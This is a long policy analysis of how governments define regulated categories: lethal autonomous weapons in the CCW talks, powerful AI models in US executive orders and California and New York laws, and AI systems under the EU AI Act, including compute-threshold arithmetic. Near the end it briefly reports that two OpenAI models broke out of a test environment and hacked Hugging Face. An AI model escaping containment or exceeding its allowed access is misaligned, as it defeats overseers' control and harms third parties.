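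Turkey's statement on the last day shows how a government could accept the report while opposing nearly everything its supporters hoped to do with it. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no legal obligations and that each "must" in the text only restates duties a state already has. It called paragraph 25 "descriptive". It also repeated its position that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

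Many other governments had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil said so on 31 August on behalf of 39 CCW parties, and Algeria did so for the African parties. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" allowed both camps to adopt the same text. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus. Consensus here meant that no party had objected, not that all 128 governments wanted new rules.

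### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly while the description was being developed. At the GGE in September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement that Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) called a highlight of the session. By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026). Of these, 66 were CCW parties, just over half of the 128. The UN General Assembly had also asked the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

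The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to do so by the end of 2026. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

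*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the US was expected to oppose talks on a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that 130 countries supported a binding instrument and about a dozen opposed one, including the US, Russia and Israel. Under the consensus rule, any one of those opponents could block agreement.

The conference ran into Saturday, 21 November. The parties will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributed the outcome to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations.

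The verb "elaborate" lets diplomats draft a text before deciding its legal status. A government that wants a treaty can treat the two years as treaty negotiations, while one that opposes a treaty can take part throughout and then insist on a declaration. The CCW's similarly hedged 2007 mandate on cluster munitions produced no agreement.

### Was the missing definition the obstacle?

For years some scholars had suspected that governments demanded a definition to delay negotiations. The events of 2026 provide a partial test. If the US and Russia had held back mainly because nobody knew what the talks would cover, an agreed description should have changed their positions. On 31 August the US delegate said that agreeing on a description would be "a tremendous advance". The group agreed on one four days later, but eleven weeks after that both governments still opposed a binding treaty.

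Russia's own objections had little to do with definitions, so a better description would not answer them. At the preparatory meeting in September, it welcomed the report but said that existing law fully applied to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It added that the weapons had big advantages and could even reduce harm.

The test has limits. Paragraph 25 is provisional, and a cautious defence ministry could reasonably want something firmer before negotiating binding rules. Governments may also have agreed only because no treaty would automatically follow, in which case we can infer little about how they would behave in a real negotiation. Opposing a treaty also does not prove that a government's earlier requests for a definition were insincere, since it can want clarity and still dislike the rules.

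The description may have helped with governments that were less firmly opposed. France explicitly rejected negotiating new law in 2018. In August 2026 it praised paragraph 25 in detail for clarifying which systems an instrument would cover, and it joined Brazil's statement that the text could serve as a basis for negotiations. The war in Ukraine and the spread of armed drones could also explain the change, so nobody can say how much the wording contributed.

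The conference was divided, and so were opinions of its November decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. The case for progress is that the parties have a common description, a set of elements and a date, and that the GGE's mandate has changed from formulating elements to working on an accord.

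Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the legal advocacy group Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not settle anything the GGE had left open. That warning looks well founded, because the main open question is whether the result will be law, and more drafting cannot decide that.

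A treaty has enough supporters to start negotiations outside the CCW. The 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate outnumber the 46 governments that joined the Oslo declaration on cluster munitions in 2007. But Brazil's group, which included France, Germany and Pakistan, asked for negotiations "within the CCW", and several of its members might not join a process without Russia and the US.

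## US executive orders and state laws on powerful AI models

A US president can define a category of dangerous technology without a consensus. President Biden did so for AI by signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump abolished the category by signing another order on 20 January 2025. California and New York defined their own categories, and in June 2026 Trump ordered a new federal one whose boundary is secret.

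### A definition in words and a number

Biden's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, is useful in many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met the definition still counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

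The order's phrase about easy modification addressed the problem that a developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas, and somebody else can then train it to answer them. But the order did not specify how much skill or money a modification could require and still count as "easy". The drafters of a 2026 bill to ban superintelligence later reused the phrase.

A company cannot apply such a definition before training because it does not yet know what the model will be able to do, but it does know roughly how much computing it will use. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department set them, the reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies above these thresholds had to tell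 the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed when testers tried to make it do harm.

This was a delegated definition that described the government's concerns and set a temporary numerical threshold for when companies had to file a report.

The executive order did not need other parties' agreement, so it is hard to say who accepted its definition. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, adopted the term "dual-use foundation model" for its report on openly available models but noted that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without a minimum size. State legislators copied the order's computing threshold but dropped the minimum model size.

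The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. He had campaigned against the whole order as a danger to innovation, and there is little sign that the wording of one definition influenced him. The rescission ended the order's reporting duties. It also ended the Commerce Department's task of revising the threshold, so states kept using a number meant as a stopgap.

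### Working out training compute

For most language models, anyone who knows two figures can estimate training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the American threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

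The table adds a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, and two invented models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so the formula uses the smaller figure.

| Model | Parameters used | Tokens | Training compute | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
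| Invented large model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% |
| Invented small model | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.8% |

Llama 3.1 405B shows how the two tests in Biden's order could give different results. Anyone can download and retrain the model, so it may well have met the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". But it fell below the interim computing threshold, so Meta did not have to report it.

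### What the number misses

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by training its earlier model, V3, further. By the company's own figures, this took about 5% as much chip time as V3's original training, yet R1 was far better than V3 at mathematics and programming. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of a state bill, lists R1 among "modern frontier models", although R1's training used only about a thirtieth of the computation in the bill's own threshold for a frontier model.

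Reasoning models also tend to do better on hard problems when they are given more time. The extra computing happens after training, so a threshold based on training compute does not count it.

A third gap comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. If the hypothetical large model in the table writes the 2 trillion tokens that train the small one, the small model may acquire much of the large model's skill. But the formula includes only the small model's own training, which is less than 1% of the threshold. DeepSeek used distillation to pass on some of R1's reasoning ability to models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

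A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. The committee's analysis cites a projection that developers would train some models in 2026 with roughly 100 times the compute they used in 2023. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including many that are no longer near the frontier.

Compute is still hard to replace as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and an outsider who knows the model's size and data can check the result. A test of dangerous capability measures something closer to the risk, but the developer has to build the model first, and people can then argue about whether the testers tried hard enough. After vetoing a first bill on frontier models, the governor of California appointed a working group to advise on them. It warned against relying on any single threshold and wanted lawmakers to be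 able to replace the measure as well as raise or lower the threshold.

### California's two bills and New York's

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a cost test. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the final definition required a covered model to cost more than $100 million to train, or to be a version of such a model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency could later revise the compute figures. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that companies spending less than $100 million were exempt, and that only a new law could change this.

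The cost test protected start-ups, but it would have weakened over time. If the price of computing halved, a training run that once cost $100 million would cost $50 million, and the law would no longer cover the resulting model even though it was just as capable.

SB 1047 would have required developers of models in this category to adopt safety protocols before training them and to be able to shut them down completely. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and the state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

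Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected to the definition, writing that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Biden's order had partly dealt with that problem by setting a lower threshold for biological models, but SB 1047 had no such threshold. Newsom also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting.

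A year later he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), again sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, which closes part of the gap that reasoning models exposed. The text does not mention compute used to train a teacher model. It also requires a foundation model to be trained on "a broad data set", so a model trained only on genetic sequences probably falls outside the law, however large it is.

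New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The table compares that version with the two California bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act (as passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million |
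| Who has the main duties | Anyone who trains one | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million training such models |
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| Who can revise the definition | A state agency, except for the cost test | The legislature, after yearly advice | The legislature |
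| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |

The RAISE Act was the only one of the three to cover distilled models explicitly. Before it was amended, its penalties equaled those SB 1047 would have imposed on the maker of a $100 million model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including a $500 million revenue threshold and much lower penalties.

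### How SB 53 changed on the way

Wiener's second bill narrowed as it went through the legislature. The committee's analysis lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also merged the separate term "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The final law is broader in one respect, because it lowered the casualty threshold to 50 people. An earlier version, described in a previous analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had set it at more than 100.

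Legislators also changed who could update the definitions. SB 1047 would have given that power to a new state board. An early version of SB 53 gave it to the attorney general, but the final version only lets the California Department of Technology recommend changes each year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, which is a reason to keep it, though the department may also propose tests based on capabilities.

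California's law defines precisely which companies it covers, but it defines the risks they have to look for much more loosely. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. Large developers choose the thresholds at which a capability could pose such a risk and publish how they choose them, so California in effect lets the companies it regulates define what counts as a dangerous capability.

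### Did the definitions change anyone's mind?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. It did endorse SB 53. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, Anthropic welcomed disclosure rules in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." It also approved of exempting smaller companies, so the bill's definition of which companies it covered played some part in the endorsement.

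The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked Wiener for his amendments but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further. They objected that it focused on large developers, even though DeepSeek had shown that a small company can build a powerful model. Legislators had raised the revenue threshold to satisfy the bill's opponents, and some opponents now cited that threshold as a defect. The working group had also cautioned in its report against tests based on a company's size. But a better definition would not have met the groups' other demands for weaker whistleblower rules, more protection for trade secrets and 60 days to correct violations before any penalty.

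Newsom's change of position is the clearest evidence that the duties mattered more than the definition. He rejected SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, then signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test that limits its main duties to the biggest companies. If the definition had been his main objection, he should have objected to SB 53 at least as much. The biggest change was the lighter burden on developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the state cannot block the release of a model as too risky. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

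This comparison can't cleanly separate the effect of the definitions from other effects, because Wiener changed the duties at the same time and Newsom had meanwhile received the expert report he asked for. The definitions and duties also interact. "Unreasonable risk" is an alarming phrase in a law that forbids releasing a model which poses one, because a court will decide afterwards what was reasonable. "Catastrophic risk" is equally open to argument in borderline cases, but a company can accept that more easily if its main duty is to describe how it handles the risk.

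### The federal orders of 2025 and 2026

Trump's first orders on AI removed Biden's rules without replacing the category of models they covered. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the "onerous" ones. It gave examples of what to look for but no general test of when a law is onerous, which left officials free to choose their targets. Pillsbury reported that the Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. In June 2026, members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

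By then the administration had its own reason to single out the most powerful models. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order created the category of "covered frontier model" but set no threshold for it, in computing operations or any other measure. The order directed officials to develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models to designate.

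This definition is delegated, and the public sees neither the test nor the result. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

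A capability test avoids the main faults of a compute threshold, since it could catch a small distilled model that is good at hacking. Officials have a plausible reason to keep the test secret, because publishing it might reveal what the NSA knows about cyberattacks and help developers train their models to pass. But secrecy prevents companies from working out whether their models are covered, which they could do with a public threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The category is narrower than Biden's, which included biological weapons and loss of control.

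Readers have interpreted "covered frontier model" differently. SiliconANGLE described it as a model with particularly advanced cybersecurity capabilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from a left-leaning think tank, described it as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of its day. A model that excels at biology but cannot hack might meet the second description but not the first.

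The government acted before officials had finished the test. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to compulsory licensing, although it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The law professor Rozenshtein called the letter to Anthropic "standardless". Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no basis in statute. That argument may not help a company under export controls, which rest on separate legislation.

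The government already had other powers and needed nobody's agreement, so the missing definition did not delay enforcement the way it might have in a treaty negotiation. The lack of a definition mainly affected the companies, which had to guess what officials would accept. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to a competitor, so its cooperation is poor evidence that it agreed with the category.

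*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

On 29 September, Trump signed another order, which made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it as the start of an era. Campaigners had been using nearly the same word only for AI far more capable than today's, which they were asking governments to prohibit. In federal documents, the term can now refer to existing AI, such as software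 that sorts mail.

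## The EU AI Act

The European Union also lets officials decide which AI models carry the strictest duties, but under a public law, the AI Act, that sets an initial numerical threshold and gives companies a right to object. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament then each wrote their own version, and all three institutions had to agree on one text. Much of the difficulty lay in defining "AI system" and deciding which general-purpose models need extra rules. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

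### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Commission first defined AI as software developed with techniques from a list: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical methods, including search and optimisation. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reported worries that this definition was too broad and might also leave loopholes. A list of techniques can have both faults, because it covers trivial uses of old methods and misses new methods until someone adds them. The Commission had reserved the power to update the list for this reason.

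Governments worried mainly that the definition was too broad. They feared the law would cover traditional software, according to a Euractiv report quoted in ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*. In December 2022 the Council dropped the statistical methods from the definition and required a system to have "elements of autonomy". Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) explains that the Commission could still specify later what the logic- and knowledge-based approaches included.

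In June 2023 Parliament dropped the list of techniques and adopted a definition close to that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Governments outside Europe also used the OECD definition, so companies could expect a similar test in several markets, and the new wording named no techniques that could go out of date. But it covered any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions, which on a literal reading includes a great deal of ordinary software.

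The OECD revised its definition that November, and the negotiators adopted most of the new wording. Under the final Article 3(1), an AI system must be a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The word "infers" separates AI from other software. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, adds that the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people.

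The law firm CMS, in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, describes the Act's definition of an AI system as a compromise between flexibility and legal certainty. The definition took effect on 2 February 2025. The Commission published guidelines on it four days later and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

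The table applies the four versions to some simple systems.

| System | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosis program built from doctors' knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loan scoring by logistic regression, an old statistical method | Yes | Probably | Yes | Disputable |
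| Chess program that searches ahead but does not learn | Yes | Disputable | Probably | No |
| Forecast that repeats last week's average temperature | Probably | No | Disputable | No |

The last column depends on some awkward reasoning. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list search methods among the techniques that make something AI, then exclude a chess program that works by searching. They also exclude systems that speed up or approximate "well established" methods such as logistic regression, and suggest that many years of use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. A bank that has scored loans with logistic regression for decades could read that as an exemption. A regulator could answer that the passage is about improving optimisation, not judging customers. In *European Commission publishes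 guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the law firm Reed Smith complained that the guidelines lack the "grip" a company needs to assess its own case with certainty.

Governments could accept this loose definition because meeting it triggers very few obligations by itself. The heavy duties apply to narrower categories, such as AI used in hiring or credit, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Norway's delegate used the same argument in 2026 to defend a broad description of autonomous weapons.

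### The revolt of November 2023

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use, so it barely covered models with no particular use. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Parliament added duties for developers of all "foundation models". Spain, which chaired the Council in late 2023, proposed tiers, with stricter rules for more powerful models, and the talks made progress.

Then France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against legal rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of "untested norms", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Companies would publish technical data sheets on their models, and Euractiv (2023) reported that they would face no sanctions at first. The three countries wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems and their uses, but not the underlying models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional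 negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. The developers Mistral, from France, and Aleph Alpha, from Germany, had lobbied for this.

Under the Council's voting rules, four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. The three governments represented well over 40%, so they needed only one more state of any size, although none of them had the individual veto that every CCW party has. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's account from that month, warned that the reversal could jeopardise the whole Act. The Commission responded with a compromise text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules.

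Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and used "systemic risk" to mark the upper tier. Parliament got binding duties for developers of both tiers, while the three governments got a code as the main means of complying with those duties and an initial threshold that apparently no European company had yet reached. In February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text.

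The change of name from Parliament's "foundation models" to the final Act's "general-purpose models" probably mattered less than these concessions. The two terms cover roughly the same models, and the three governments had objected to legal duties on those models.

### How a model comes to have "systemic risk"

A general-purpose model falls into the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to those capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

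This boundary moves with the technology. Suppose model A is the best in the world in January and model B overtakes it in June. Model A is no safer than before, but it no longer matches the best model. It stays in the upper tier if "the most advanced" means the top ten models, but may drop out if it means only the top one. The Act does not specify which reading applies.

Developers could hardly apply that test themselves, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of that. The EU threshold has the same gaps as the American one, with a partial exception for distillation, because Recital 111, the official explanation of the rule, counts computing used to generate synthetic training data.

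In the earlier example of distillation, a model with 1 trillion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens to train one with 70 billion. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁴ in total, while training the small model takes only 8.4 × 10²³. If both count, the small model goes from 8% of the threshold to 48%.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it. With the notification, it may argue that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company bears the burden of proof, much as governments did when they wanted to exempt a cluster munition in 2008, but those governments had to argue in front of the other states. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic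 risk, subject to trade secrets, but not the companies' arguments or its replies.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the computing used, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and its number of users. The annex doesn't weight these criteria, but a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so a modest model with many customers could qualify. The Commission's research service has published an outside study of that criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025). Six months after a designation, the company can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

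The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which it adopts alone and which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. California's officials, by contrast, can only recommend a new threshold to the legislature.

### What the Act left to others

Much of the meaning of these terms lies outside the Act.

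| Question the Act left open | Who answers it | Answer by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a borderline program an "AI system"? | The Commission in guidelines, then the Court of Justice | Non-binding guidelines |
| How general is a "general-purpose" model? | The Commission in guidelines | Usually, more than 10²³ operations |
| Which models are among the most advanced? | The Commission, by delegated act or designation | Threshold still 10²⁵ |
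| How should a developer manage systemic risk? | Outside experts, in a Code of Practice | Code published in July 2025 |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Each developer, under the Code | Varies by company |
| What must a high-risk system do in detail? | European standards bodies | Standards late, duties postponed |

The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, two weeks before developers' duties began. Under the guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The 70-billion-parameter model above would therefore be in the lower tier. The Commission's consultation draft that spring had proposed 10²², so the final threshold excluded many smaller models.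 Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, found that the Commission had changed its position on several points.

A company that retrains another company's model also needs to know whether it has made a new model and taken on the developer's duties. The guidelines suggest it has if the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes that the Commission offered only indicative criteria for deciding this, with no complete list or method.

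The Code of Practice covers the duties themselves. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and submitted it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and names four risks that all their developers must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. This list is far more specific than the Act's definition of systemic risk. But each developer sets its own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

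### Who signed the Code

Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance with the Act in some other way. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the AI Office also promised to work closely with developers in the first year, particularly those that had signed. That gave companies a reason to sign regardless of what they thought of the text.

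The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach". No Chinese company was on the list, according to TechInformed.

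Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that it created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He objected to both the vagueness and the burden, so it is unclear from his statement which mattered more. xAI's choice is more informative, because it accepted the chapter with the loosest central concept, systemic risk, and rejected the ones on copyright and transparency, where the duties are more concrete.

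### Delay, amendment and the first enforcement

Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. Legislators had left the detail to standards bodies, and the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

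The same amendment narrowed the definition of a "safety component", a role that can make AI in a product high-risk. The old wording covered any component whose failure endangers people or property. Under the new approach, software has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes software meant solely for convenience or performance. This gives weight to what a maker says its product is for. Campaigners fought this kind of test in the landmine rules, and the GGE declined to adopt it for autonomous weapons two months after the amendment.

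Parliament said the amendment kept the Act's main provisions. The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that they had only given Brussels more time. She thinks the Act overregulates, so she wanted deeper cuts.

Legislators did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

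On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach until then had been "very cooperative".

In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent incidents. Campaigners and researchers were urging the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines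 and removal from the market if necessary.

### Did delegation save the law?

The argument that vagueness helped the EU reach a deal rests on the negotiations of November 2023. Parliament wanted binding rules on the most powerful models, and three large governments wanted none. To write every duty into the Act, negotiators would have had to settle in a few weeks what the Code's drafters later took most of a year to work out. They agreed instead on who would decide the details, and each side could hope for a favorable outcome later. The CCW's parties can also sign a text and postpone deciding what it means, but they have nobody to settle it for them. In the EU, the Commission settled much of it within 20 months of the deal, without requiring unanimity.

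We can't test whether the agreement depended on delegation, though. European elections were due in June 2024, and France, Germany and Italy would have been blamed for blocking the EU's best-known technology law. They also won substantive concessions, which might have been enough to secure their support without any delegation.

Critics can argue that delegation moved the dispute to settings where companies have more influence and the public sees less. The AI Office held separate workshops for model developers while the experts were drafting the Code. The Commission's tenfold change to the lower threshold came out of a consultation that few voters probably noticed. A developer that contests its model's status deals only with the Commission. An open letter that Uuk summarises points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, including how much computing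 they used, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those reports.

The dispute over the 10²⁵ threshold fits neither account well. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own firms. Some experts without that interest, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also wanted it revised. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to cross the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to changing it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, its online copy of the rule, still gave 10²⁵ in late November.

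So two of the EU's most powerful governments had not got what they wanted from the Commission, which is poor evidence both of capture and of the flexibility that was supposed to justify delegation. The Act reserves its upper tier for models that match the most advanced, but the presumption now covers many that plainly don't, and a small developer has to prove that its model is an exception.

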